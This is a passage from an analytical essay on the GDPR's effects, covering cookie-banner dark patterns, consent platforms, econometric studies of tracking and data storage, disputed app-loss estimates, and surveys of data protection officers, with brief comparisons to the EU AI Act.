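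In one study, researchers accepted the banners on half of a list of about 20,000 popular sites, then visited the other half with the cookies they had collected. On about 50% of the sites whose banners they could reject, the browser sent at least one of the old tracking cookies before they made any choice. Clicking "reject" had no effect until they reloaded the page, and even then the browser still sent 75% of those cookies on average.

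Refusing tracking on one site gives limited protection to someone who has accepted it on another. The crawler accepted cookies on 5,915 sites. Of these, 90 sites that required visitors to accept tracking or pay set more than 35% of the cookies that later reappeared elsewhere.

### Newer patterns

Singh and colleagues built a tool called UMBRA for their 2026 study of newer dark patterns. It clicks through a site's banner and compares the cookies at each stage. The team ran it between January and October 2025. The table gives shares of the sites where UMBRA detected a banner, calculated from the study's counts.

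| Pattern | What UMBRA looks for | EU sites (838) | Top global sites (1,038) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies before consent | Cookies on arrival, before any click | 45% | 69% |
| Fake opt-out | Cookies after the visitor refuses | 23% | 24% |
| Extra clicks to refuse | More clicks than accepting takes, or no way to refuse | 62% | 59% |
| No way to withdraw | No link or icon for changing the choice later | 43% | 41% |
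| Difficult withdrawal | Extra steps, or no notice that withdrawal is possible | 33% | 42% |
| Pay to refuse | A fee for refusing tracking | 9% | 4% |

The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, yet on about three-quarters of the EU sites, UMBRA either found no way to withdraw or rated withdrawal as difficult. Its standard is strict, however. A site fails if withdrawal takes even one more click than consent, or if the first screen doesn't mention that withdrawal is possible. The paper gives 57% for difficult withdrawal in the EU, but that percentage appears to leave out the sites with no way to withdraw.

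The rate of fake opt-outs is less certain. UMBRA flags any cookie it finds after a refusal, which could include a harmless one that records the refusal. But the 838 sites include some with no reject option to test, which would lower the rate. UMBRA's results for older patterns are also open to doubt. It reported no highlighted accept buttons on any site, although the same paper links that pattern to two large consent platforms and other researchers find it widespread.

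Pay-to-refuse banners charge visitors for opting out. The Spanish news site El Confidencial, for example, asked for €36, and Meta has made its users a comparable offer. Singh and colleagues count this as a dark pattern because the GDPR requires people to be able to refuse without detriment. *Using Salient Object Detection* rates such banners "likely compliant" because most data protection authorities allow them at a fair price. UMBRA's measurements therefore partly reflect a legal dispute rather than clear disobedience.

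### Whom the consent platforms serve

Websites pay for the consent banners their visitors use. Publishers that depend on advertising want a consent platform to protect them from regulators and to get as many visitors as possible to accept. If fines are unlikely, the acceptance rate matters more. Quantcast, one of the largest platforms, publicised that more than 90% of users had consented through its banners, a figure more likely to attract publishers than to reassure their readers.

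*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* shows a platform adjusting its product in this way. In August 2022 it added a "reject all" button for visitors protected by the GDPR. In December it added an "X" that counted as refusal, blurred the page behind the banner and gave the reject and accept buttons the same colour. The refusal rate rose above 70%.

The platform then tried to reduce refusals by removing the blur and moving the banner to the bottom of the page, and refusals fell to 55%. Neither change took away a button or broke an obvious rule. Visitors in other countries saw a banner without "reject all" or the "X", and barely 10% of them refused. Because several features changed at once, these before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate the effect of each. They do show that the company watched the refusal rate and redesigned the banner when it rose.

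Consent management platforms (CMPs) can steer website owners too. In *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022) installed the platforms' products on an empty website to see what a new customer would experience. They found that the platforms pushed customers towards paid plans and that the default pop-ups often broke the law. An owner who bought a banner to comply, and trusted its settings, could break the law without knowing it. The 2020 study of British sites also found that popular set-up tools let customers treat scrolling or browsing as consent, even after the customers had said they had European visitors.

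It is also unclear how much legal responsibility platforms have for these designs. IAB Europe describes them as processors, which leaves the main responsibility with the website. Santos, Nouwens and colleagues question that label in *What are Consent Management Platforms under the GDPR* by examining what the platforms do. If a platform helps decide why and how websites collect data, it may be a controller as well, with duties of its own.

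### Letting the browser answer

Moving the choice out of the banner is one way to reduce the influence of websites and platforms. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed Article 88b of the GDPR, people could set a preference once in their browser. The browser would send it to each site in machine-readable form, and the site would have to honour it.

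Experience with existing signals suggests that the legal duty matters most. P3P, an early system for expressing privacy preferences through the browser, never caught on, partly because nobody pressured browser makers to use it. Rasaii and colleagues tested a newer signal, Global Privacy Control, and found that switching it on reduced the old tracking cookies by an average of 30%, which is useful for a single setting but leaves most of them in place.

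Article 88b may not become law. The Council, which represents the member states, removed it from its draft on 18 June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and singles out Google and the German government. In September, 19 digital rights groups asked the EU to restore the article.

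The Council left Article 88b out of the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October, which Rijo describes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Websites would still ask for consent themselves, except for six purposes such as measuring ads matched to the page. After a refusal, they would have to wait at least four months before asking again. This would stop sites from wearing people down with daily requests, but sites would still decide how to design the request. Parliament has yet to take a position and is expected to do so in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Article 88b can return only if Parliament backs it and then wins over the member states.

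Even a binding signal would not remove every conflict of interest. Google sells advertising and makes Chrome, so it would design the setting for many of the people its ads are meant to reach. But a regulator would have a handful of browsers to inspect instead of hundreds of thousands of banners.

### When the regulated company designs the choice

The GDPR sets the conditions for valid consent but leaves banner design to companies, which usually earn more when people agree. A company can test several versions and keep the one that gets the most consent, while a regulator generally sees only that version. If the regulator bans one feature, the company can comply and use another to recover some of the lost consent, as the platform did when it moved its banner to the bottom of the page.

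The AI Act's rules on human oversight leave companies similar room to steer people through design. The provider of a CV-screening system designs the interface where a recruiter accepts or overrides the system's ranking, and the employer who buys it wants to fill jobs quickly. If accepting the ranking takes one click but overriding it takes four clicks and a written explanation, the recruiter will probably seldom override it, despite having the power to do so.

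## Did the GDPR reduce tracking and other harm?

People in the EU were probably tracked less than they would have been without the GDPR. Estimates of the reduction range from less than 10% to about 80%, partly because some researchers compared websites before and after May 2018 while others opened the same sites from inside and outside the EU. European companies also came to store less data than similar American ones. It is much less clear whether the law reduced other harm, such as data breaches.

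A few years ago, the evidence that the GDPR had reduced tracking looked weaker. *Cookie Banners and Privacy Policies* (Kretschmer, Pennekamp and Wehrle, 2021) reviewed studies of the web published between 2018 and February 2021. It linked the GDPR to an increase of nearly 40% in consent banners and about 60% in the volume of privacy policies, but found no strong evidence that tracking had declined.

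### How economists isolate the law's effect

Tracking had been growing since the 1990s, so it could have been higher in 2019 than in 2017 even if the GDPR slowed its growth. Economists therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the law. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, measures the change in a group that the law covers and subtracts the change in a group that it does not.

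Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, applied this method to 294 websites between May 2017 and December 2019. They classed 67 sites as European because each had an EU country's domain ending or drew more visitors from the EU than from elsewhere, and they used the other 227 as the control group. For each site they counted trackers, which are pieces of outside software that collect data about users while doing a job such as showing ads or measuring traffic.

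| Websites | Average trackers before the GDPR | Average trackers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Other | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |

The estimated effect is the change on European sites minus the change on the other sites, or about four fewer trackers per site. If European sites had added trackers as fast as the others, they would have reached 26.7 per site. They reached 22.8, which is 14.79% lower. Tracking on European sites rose by more than a third, but the law seems to have slowed the increase.

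This calculation assumes that, without the GDPR, both groups would have added the same number of trackers, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Miller and colleagues tested it by looking for false effects at earlier dates, and concluded that it probably holds. But the groups started with very different numbers of trackers, so the estimate depends on whether one expects equal growth in numbers or in percentages. When they repeated the analysis with logarithms, which compares percentage growth, the result implied about 39% fewer trackers. The original estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.1 trackers.

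The method also needs a control group that the law did not affect, which is hard to find because the GDPR reaches beyond Europe. An American news site with some European readers might remove a tracker for everyone, because running two versions of the site costs more. Tracking would then fall in the control group too, and subtracting that fall would hide part of the law's effect. Research by Peukert and others, summarised by Miller and colleagues, suggests that this happened, since trackers fell by 7.9% on EU sites and 12.5% on non-EU sites.

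To limit the problem, Miller's team compared EU users on European sites with US users on non-European sites and estimated a reduction of 2.9 trackers. They also estimated a reduction of 4.5 trackers after excluding March to June 2018, when early compliance or the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data might have distorted the result.

The choice of websites made a bigger difference. The 294 sites are those with data for every month, a requirement that probably favours popular sites. In a panel of 29,735 sites, the estimated reduction was only about one tracker per site, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

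### The drop in May 2018 and the rebound

The clearest sign that the law changed websites' conduct comes from the days around its deadline. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which outside technology companies, or vendors, each site contacted.

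One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors, and three-quarters of that drop happened within two days of the deadline. The timing strongly suggests that the GDPR caused it. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use had returned to its earlier level, but the use of advertising vendors, which had fallen the most (24%), was still down 6%.

The rebound may have happened because website owners saw little enforcement and became less cautious. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none for websites' use of these vendors until the end of 2020. According to HEC Paris, where Miller works, the number of trackers fell again after Google received a €50 million fine in 2019, then rebounded.

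But the rebound could also mean that vendor use had resumed its long growth from a lower starting point. Johnson and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no clean control group. Miller's team found that trackers on non-European sites more than doubled, which suggests that underlying growth played a large part. The GDPR could therefore have had a lasting effect even though vendor use returned to its old level by December 2018.

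The privacy benefit also depends on which kinds of trackers sites removed. Miller and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduced trackers that both collect and share personal data by about 2.2 per site, which is the kind of change lawmakers wanted. It had little effect on advertising trackers over the whole period, which fits the partial recovery that Johnson's team saw in 2018. About 30% of the estimated overall reduction came from trackers that the researchers class as essential, such as those that host a site's files or deliver them faster. Websites may have removed these to simplify compliance, but such trackers threaten privacy less than advertising profiles do.

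### Who lost business

When websites dropped vendors, they tended to keep the largest. Johnson and colleagues found that market concentration, the extent to which a few companies dominate a market, rose by 17% in the week after the GDPR took effect. Google and Facebook drove the increase. In advertising, concentration rose by 25.3%.

Concentration rose whether or not a website asked for consent, so the websites' own choices must account for most of the increase, rather than any tendency of visitors to accept companies they recognise. A website owner worried about a fine might reasonably prefer a supplier with a large legal department, or one with a better product.

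Whether the increase in concentration lasted is less certain. Overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, though advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Miller and colleagues, who followed websites for another year, found that the largest providers' trackers accounted for about 60% of the estimated reduction in trackers. They conclude that the GDPR did not necessarily increase concentration. Google and Facebook gained an advantage for some months, but there is little sign that they kept it outside advertising.

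Johnson and colleagues also found that sites with a small share of EU users cut more vendors than sites with a large share. They suggest that the way fines work may explain this. A company with 5% of its customers in the EU risks a fine based on its worldwide turnover but loses little by giving up some data on those customers. The AI Act's fines also depend on worldwide turnover, so companies with few European customers may be among the more cautious.

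### The same websites from inside and outside the EU

Later researchers avoided the problem of long-term growth by opening the same websites from different countries at about the same time. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) used servers in ten countries to visit 525 globally popular sites, staying on each for 60 seconds without answering any banner. On the 420 sites that loaded in every country, visits from Germany and Spain triggered an average of 4.8 tracker connections, 50.5% fewer than the average of 9.7 for the other eight countries.

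In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when visitors consent to tracking. They opened 743 popular sites from eight locations, once without responding to the consent banner and once after accepting everything, and counted the advertising and tracking domains each site contacted. These are the averages for sites with a banner, opened in Chrome.

| Visitor's location | Without a click | After accepting all |
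|---|---|---|
| France | 9.3 | 33.9 |
| Ohio | 48.5 | 56.2 |

Before clicking anything, the visitor in France encountered 81% fewer tracking domains than the visitor in Ohio. After both had accepted, the difference shrank to 40%, so much of the protection depends on what people click.

Prasad and colleagues cite the experiment by Habib's team, in which 72% of participants accepted everything. If 72% of visitors in France and Ohio did the same and the rest met only the trackers that load without a click, a rough estimate of the average would be 27 domains in France, still half the 54 in Ohio. This assumes that sites respect a refusal, which many do not.

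Unlike the before-and-after studies, these comparisons do not show how large the difference between countries was before 2018, and some of it may come from regional advertising markets. If advertisers pay more to reach Americans, sites have a reason to load more trackers for them regardless of the law. Prasad and colleagues therefore describe an association, not a causal effect. But if the GDPR also reduced tracking in Ohio through spillovers, comparing Ohio with France understates its effect.

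Yu's team found only moderate spillovers in the use of banners. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and many others showed one in only two or three countries. Sites that showed a banner outside the EU did not necessarily offer the same protection there. Between 37% and 46% of the sites displayed a banner outside the EU, yet tracking was about twice as high as inside it.

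South Korea's experience suggests that the text of a law is not enough to limit tracking. South Korean law requires opt-in consent, much as EU law does. But 75.9% of popular South Korean sites contacted at least one tracker without any click, compared with 44.6% of popular German sites. Only 1.8% of the South Korean sites displayed a banner. Yu and colleagues rate enforcement as high in Germany and medium in South Korea, which may explain part of the difference, though local business models probably matter too.

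### People who opted out

Counting trackers shows what websites tried to do, but not how much advertisers could still learn. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied what advertisers could learn, using data from a company that places ads on travel websites around the world. They compared sites in major European countries with sites in countries where the GDPR did not apply. The company used cookies to recognise returning visitors and predict whether they would buy. If someone refused consent, the company no longer saw them at all.

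After the GDPR, the company saw 12.5% fewer cookies. The remaining people were 8% more "trackable", meaning the company was more likely to see the same identifier again over a given period.

Aridor and colleagues give two possible reasons. Occasional visitors may trust a site less and refuse more often, leaving the regulars, or people who used to protect themselves by deleting cookies may have switched to refusing consent. Someone who deletes cookies before each of five visits looks like five people, none of whom comes back. If that person refuses consent instead, all five disappear from the data, and what remains is more accurate. The 12.5% fall in cookies may therefore overstate the share of people who opted out.

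Aridor and colleagues think that people switching from deleting cookies to refusing consent better explains the advertising results. Ad clicks and revenue fell immediately, but advertisers then began to bid more for each remaining visitor. The overall loss of revenue was not statistically significant, and the company's predictions of who would buy did not get significantly worse. The data came from only one company, but there, people who refused consent gained real privacy, while those who accepted became slightly easier to track.

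### How much data companies stored

Most companies that hold personal data are not in advertising, and a study of websites cannot show how they responded to the GDPR. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. It compared companies that operated only in the EU with companies in the same industries that operated only in the US.

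Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than they would have if they had kept pace with the American ones. Storage fell relative to the American companies in software, services and manufacturing.

The researchers checked several other explanations. EU companies might have moved data to a different cloud provider, but the results were similar when the researchers excluded companies that used more than one. Companies might have moved data to their own servers, but start-ups, which rarely have any, showed the same pattern. Cookie consent cannot be the whole explanation either, because the result also held when the researchers excluded companies that used web services.

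This is some of the best evidence that the GDPR changed more than notices, because adding a banner or privacy policy doesn't reduce how much data a company stores. However, the records show only how much data companies kept, not whether it was personal or sensitive, so deleting a large archive of old videos would count for more than deleting a short list of patients' diagnoses. The study also leaves out multinationals, which include the companies that hold the most data about people.

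Demirer and colleagues then estimated that companies behaved as if the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive, through security requirements, record-keeping and the risk of penalties. The increase was 28% in software and 15% in manufacturing. Total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing, because companies spend far more on computing than on storing data, and both are a small part of most budgets. Across the industries studied, the increase in production costs totalled €18.1 billion a year.

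Smaller companies faced larger increases in the cost of data. They have to understand the same law as large companies, but have fewer people to share the work. The figures don't include possible effects on innovation or the value of the privacy people gained.

### Did a third of apps disappear?

The largest claim about lost innovation concerns mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and cut new app launches by 47.2%. New apps that went on to become popular fell almost as sharply as new apps overall, so some of the missing apps would have been valuable. The economists estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by 32% in the long run.

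According to a reply from the University of Oxford (2022), another likely cause was Google's removal of apps from its store. In December 2017 Google had announced that apps must work with newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and another half a million by the end of April.

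Apple's store is a rough control group, because the GDPR applied there too but Google's purge did not. Apple's store lost about 8% of its apps before the GDPR and about 10% in the following quarters, with no sudden drop comparable to Google's. Janßen's team had considered changes in Google's policies but thought they came too early or too late to explain the departures, which is hard to accept given the reply's timeline.

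Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR probably removed some apps, but the one-third figure is not reliable. The estimated loss to consumers is also doubtful, because it assumes that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps. The remaining apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, but this partly continued an earlier trend.

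Johnson and colleagues cite research that found venture capital investment in EU technology companies fell when the GDPR arrived. This could have slowed the creation of new companies, though it doesn't show which products people missed as a result.

### Requests for personal data and breach notices

The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, generally within a month. Kretschmer and colleagues concluded that, in practice, online services commonly make it difficult or impossible for people to see or delete their data. Most privacy policies either lacked required information, such as whom to contact with a request, or presented it in a form that was hard to use. The reviewers blamed the companies' business models in many cases, along with data protection authorities' lack of involvement.

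Even a high response rate would not prove that this right works, because a company could reply on time with a customer's name and address but leave out the advertising profile it had built. To detect the omission, a researcher would need to know what the company held, for example by opening an account and using it for several months before sending the request.

Breach notification has a similar measurement problem. Companies must report most breaches to the authority and also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The number of notices doesn't show how well companies prevent breaches, because if it rises, companies may be suffering more breaches or reporting more of those they would once have kept quiet.

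There is no good evidence that the GDPR made breaches less common. Demirer's team found a fall in stored data, which may have left less for attackers to steal, but they did not count breaches. Breaches may not have fallen, since Johnson and colleagues cite research from 2011 in which privacy regulation increased them.

### Less data use, or only better notices?

Websites dropped vendors within days of the GDPR deadline, and manufacturers stored less data. These results suggest that the regulation meaningfully reduced data use. Costs rose more for smaller companies, which would explain why websites kept Google and Facebook when they cut other suppliers.

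Other results suggest that the law mainly changed notices. Banners and privacy policies grew quickly, while advertising trackers hardly declined over the longer period. Websites' use of vendors returned to its old level within months, and people still struggled to obtain their own data. In France, clicking "accept" more than tripled the number of tracking domains.

The storage results are the hardest to explain as a change in notices alone. On the web, though, notices are harder to separate from conduct, because adding a banner can itself change what a site does. Many sites hold back trackers in the EU until the visitor agrees, so people who ignore the banner are protected. How much tracking the law prevents then depends on how many people accept, which the website can influence through its design.

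Measuring the AI Act's effects will require the same kind of comparison. Researchers could compare high-risk systems already on sale before December 2027, which can stay outside the rules, with systems launched later. But providers choose their launch dates, and those with the weakest systems have the most reason to launch before that date. The later systems might then look safer even if the law had improved none of them.

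## What did the new compliance profession change inside companies?

The GDPR made hundreds of thousands of organisations appoint someone to monitor their use of personal data. Most privacy professionals think the law improved how companies handle data, yet about three-quarters of them expect an inspector to find relevant violations at an average company. Time, standing and how closely regulators look probably determine whether these staff change products or mainly produce documents. Most data protection officers have little time for the job.

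### How the profession grew

In 2017 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the field's main professional body, estimated that the GDPR would create a need for at least 75,000 data protection officers worldwide. That was far too low. Fennessy (2019), in *Study*, estimated that 500,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered an officer by the law's first anniversary, extrapolating from 376,306 registrations in 12 countries using the number of businesses in each country. Germany accounted for close to 200,000 of these, and German law had required officers before the GDPR, so not all of the 500,000 were new. IAPP's *GDPR at Five* (2023) put registrations at more than 700,000.

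These figures count organisations, and one officer can serve several. In France, almost 52,000 organisations shared just under 18,000 officers in 2019. By the end of 2025, 109,249 organisations had appointed an officer, according to CNIL (2026), and the country had about 38,000 officers. The ratio stayed at just under three organisations per officer. If that ratio held across Europe, 700,000 registrations would mean about 240,000 people, most of whom also have another job.

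Some organisations that must appoint a data protection officer still have not done so. Every French municipality needs one, but only 52.1% had one in 2025 (*RGPD & Mutualisation*, 2025). This is among the easiest GDPR duties for a regulator to check, because organisations must send the authority their officer's contact details.

A market for training and software grew alongside the profession. The IAPP has more than 90,000 members worldwide and has awarded 100,000 certifications, although many members deal mainly with other countries' laws. Its directory of privacy technology vendors listed 51 companies in early 2017 and 259 about three years later. The listed vendors include the consent platforms that supply most cookie banners.

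Privacy teams may have stopped growing. In an IAPP survey (2023), 33% of privacy teams had grown over the year and 14% had shrunk. By January 2026, ISACA, an association for IT security and audit professionals, was reporting that privacy teams were shrinking and under increasing stress.

### What an officer can and cannot do

The GDPR requires an organisation to appoint a data protection officer if it is a public authority, or if its core business involves regular, large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records. Others may appoint one voluntarily. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and several organisations can share one.

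Data protection officers have protections that are unusual for company staff. The company must involve them in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, give them the resources they need and let them report directly to the highest level of management. It may not tell them how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it.

A data protection officer advises the company, monitors whether it complies and deals with the data protection authority, but management decides what to do with the data and answers for that decision. An officer who thinks a product breaks the law can therefore warn the board but cannot stop the launch. The Court of Justice reinforced this separation in February 2023, when it ruled in a case about the company X-FAB Dresden that an officer may have a conflict of interests if they hold another role in which they determine why and how the company uses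 personal data. For example, someone who had approved a marketing database could hardly judge independently whether it was lawful.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national authorities coordinate their work, examined how companies apply the rules on data protection officers. For its report *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), 25 authorities collected 17,490 responses. In the median country, 46% of officers worked full time. About 46% of respondents said the officer reported to top management only once or twice a year, and in four countries at least 30% said the company did not expect the officer to do so at all.

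Many companies also mixed the data protection officer's advisory role with decision-making. On average across countries, 21% of respondents said the officer took part in decisions about data use, and 36% said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments. In the median country, about 70% said the officer monitored impact assessments, which is one of the officer's legal tasks, so an officer who also writes them is checking their own work.

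The EDPB called the results of its *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) encouraging. Most officers said they had the skills and means to do the job, received no instructions on how to do it, and saw their companies follow their advice fairly often. No more than 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job. However, the data are skewed in companies' favor, because companies gave 15,108 of the responses and officers only 2,382, and a company that ignores its officer has little reason to tell the regulator.

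*Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (CNIL, 2026) surveyed 2,390 French data protection officers about their own work in November 2025. Of these, 77% had no team and 66% had no budget. Among those employed inside an organisation, 60% spent a quarter of their working time or less on data protection. The survey sorted officers into three profiles by scoring their time, budget, team, experience, training and employer's size.

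| | Occasional officers (32%) | Intermediate (52%) | Professional (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a budget | 4% | 35% | 93% |
| Have a team | 11% | 21% | 53% |
| Spend at least three-quarters of their time on the role | 2% | 23% | 71% |
| Work for an organisation with 1,000 or more staff | 8% | 23% | 69% |
| Are always or often involved in AI projects | 43% | 58% | 72% |
| Know the AI Act well | 9% | 28% | 46% |

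The gaps in the first four rows partly result from the survey's method, because it used those features to define the profiles. The last two rows are more informative. Officers with resources take part in new projects much more often. That could be because a budget and a team make an officer harder to leave out, or because large organisations generally have more formal procedures.

### Two theories of what compliance staff do

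The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the more pessimistic theory by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law, research she collected in *Working Law* (2016). The law banned discrimination but said little about what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers created anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which other employers copied. Judges eventually began to treat the existence of such procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. In effect, companies helped write the law that applied to them. Edelman called these procedures symbolic structures but acknowledged that some also bring real change.

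The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied this account to privacy, notably in *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on interviews with privacy staff, lawyers and engineers at technology companies. Privacy law is full of open terms, such as the GDPR's "appropriate technical and organisational measures". In Waldman's account, privacy professionals and software vendors translate these terms into checklists, records and training courses. The company can then show a completed checklist while its engineers design products much as before. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Many of the privacy staff care about privacy, but their job rewards work that a manager can count.

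Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). Before the GDPR existed, they interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. The most influential officers were in the United States and Germany, where they had access to senior management and placed privacy staff inside business units. Officers in Spain and France spent more of their effort meeting detailed formal requirements, such as registering databases with the data protection authority.

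They attribute the strength of US privacy officers to uncertainty. The US Federal Trade Commission could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, and its view of what was unfair kept changing. No checklist could guarantee that a company was safe from enforcement, so companies needed someone senior who could anticipate the regulator and change a product before launch. German officers were strong because national law gave them an independent position and they could work with employee representatives.

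If an app's developers wanted to record each user's exact location, the privacy team in Waldman's account would receive a form after the feature was finished, check that every box had an answer and file it. In Bamberger and Mulligan's account, a privacy specialist would join the design meeting and ask whether the user's city would be enough. The app would then never collect the exact location, though the paperwork might look the same as in Waldman's account.

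Each theory relies heavily on interviews, so its findings depend on who was interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers known as leaders, who were likely to have influence and to describe it favourably. Waldman also interviewed engineers, who can better judge whether a privacy review changed anything, but the technology companies in that research earn unusually large sums from data. Neither group resembles the French officers who do the job alone for a few hours a week.

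The theories agree that vague laws give professionals room to decide what compliance means. They disagree about what happens next, which depends largely on whether regulators look at procedures or at what the company does with data. European authorities have done both when enforcing the rules on data protection officers. According to the EDPB's report, Slovenia's authority found about 520 public bodies that had not notified it of an officer, told them to fix this and took no further action. France's authority ordered 22 municipalities to appoint one. A part-timer with no budget would have satisfied either authority, as Edelman's theory would predict.

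Belgium's authority went further, issuing eight decisions between April 2020 and August 2023 on issues including data protection officers' independence, conflicts of interest and exclusion from company decisions. Poland's authority fined an organisation that had an officer but did not involve them in its use of data. The Dutch authority has treated an officer's weak position mostly as an aggravating circumstance when fining a company for misusing data. In these cases, having an officer in name did not protect the company, which gives some support to Bamberger and Mulligan's view.

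### What officers say about their own companies

The most detailed account of pressure on privacy staff is noyb's *DPO survey* (2024), which surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals working in European companies. The Austrian group brings complaints and lawsuits to enforce the GDPR.

Most respondents believed that the GDPR had "significantly improved" how companies handle personal data, and 59% thought most companies mostly complied with its core rules. But 74% said that an authority inspecting an average company that handles user data would find relevant violations. Both answers can be right, because a company can follow most of the rules and still break an important one.

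In the survey, 46% of respondents said sales and marketing departments had pressed them to limit compliance, and 32% said members of senior management had. When officers wanted changes that would improve compliance, 56% found it hard to convince marketing and 38.5% found it hard to convince senior management. And 51% said it was difficult to get suppliers outside the EU to provide compliant products.

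These results are much worse than the EDPB's figures on dismissals and penalties, but the two surveys measured different things. An officer can face pressure every month without losing their job, and one who gives in has no reason to fear dismissal. The law protects officers from being punished for doing their job, but it does little for an officer whose advice management doesn't follow.

According to the respondents, fines were the strongest influence on a company. A fine against their own company would move its decision-makers towards more compliance, said 67.4%, while 61.5% said the same of fines against other companies and 52% of damage to another company's reputation. EDPB guidelines were among the weakest influences, with 46% calling them not influential and only 23% somewhat influential. Overall, 70% thought authorities needed to issue clear decisions and enforce the law to secure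 compliance.

These answers support Bamberger and Mulligan's view that officers draw much of their influence from outside the company. Marketing cannot easily dismiss an officer's warning that a regulator may fine the company. Officers can make a similar argument by pointing to a competitor's fine, which costs their own employer nothing.

The percentages warrant caution. noyb recruited respondents through its own channels, which are likely to reach people who already follow its work and share its frustration with regulators. The group has brought more than 800 cases and litigates for stronger enforcement, and the survey supports its argument. Officers also have a professional interest in fines, which make their advice more valuable and their budgets easier to defend. The 74% figure is an opinion about an average company, which few respondents can have seen from the inside, so it does not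 measure a violation rate.

An earlier survey from a source with no such campaign found similar doubts. IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019) reports how 370 professionals in the EU and the United States assessed their own firms more than a year after the law took effect. Full compliance is a demanding standard and the figure is old, but it comes from an association whose members are paid to achieve compliance and had little to gain by admitting they had not.

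### Which duties officers find useful

In July 2025 noyb asked which GDPR duties take up privacy professionals' time and which protect people. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* uses the 510 responses left after noyb excluded people who had skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies were not subject to the GDPR.

| Duty | Work it creates | Protection for people, in respondents' view |
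|---|---|---|
| Core rules, such as having a legal basis | Considerable | Second highest of all |
| Security | Considerable | Very high |
| Privacy policies | High | Very high |
| Answering requests for personal data | Fairly low | High |
| Breach notification | Not a major burden | Reasonably good |
| Records of data use | High | Divided, but more positive than negative |
| Impact assessments | Substantial | Limited |
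| Rules on transfers outside the EU | Moderate | Low |

The respondents were most scathing about the contracts companies must sign with each supplier that handles data for them. The law assumes that the customer controls the supplier, but 85% said that suppliers often have the market power to dictate the terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not renegotiate their cloud contracts for a small accounting firm. According to 80.4% of respondents, the contracts are hardly enforceable and amount to "paper compliance". The European Commission has published standard contracts to make the process easier, but 69.9% said these had not solved the underlying problem.

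Among professionals at companies that decide how data is used, 82% said that risk assessments arrive at a predefined outcome. Waldman describes something similar, but here the people who do the paperwork are reporting it themselves.

The duties that respondents rated highly tend to be ones that people outside the company can check. An attacker may expose bad security, a customer can see whether the company has answered a request, and anyone can read a privacy policy. The company usually checks its own impact assessments and supplier contracts, and often nobody else reads them. Authorities rarely see records of data use either, but many respondents defended them, perhaps because an officer who does not know what data the company holds cannot advise on it. In companies with fewer than 250 employees, 43% of respondents said they spent over a fifth of their time on these records, even though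 the law exempts many such companies.

About 70% of the same people thought the existing rules were insufficient for large companies, so they were not asking for weaker protection. Most also wanted clearer rules, with 91.1% in favor of a list of prohibited uses of data and 83.3% in favor of a list of permitted ones. noyb's *GDPR Omnibus* (2026) presents this as a call for less documentation and clearer law, and the figures support that reading. They are harder to reconcile with Bamberger and Mulligan's theory. If uncertainty gives officers their influence, many officers would gladly give up some of that influence for a rule they can apply without an argument.

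The survey has some of the same weaknesses as the first, since noyb again recruited respondents through its social media accounts and newsletter. Most worked for organisations with at least 500 employees. Respondents also reported spending more hours on these duties than there are in a working week, so the ranking of workloads is more reliable than the reported hours. Still, they had no obvious motive to criticise impact assessments, which are a large part of their work.

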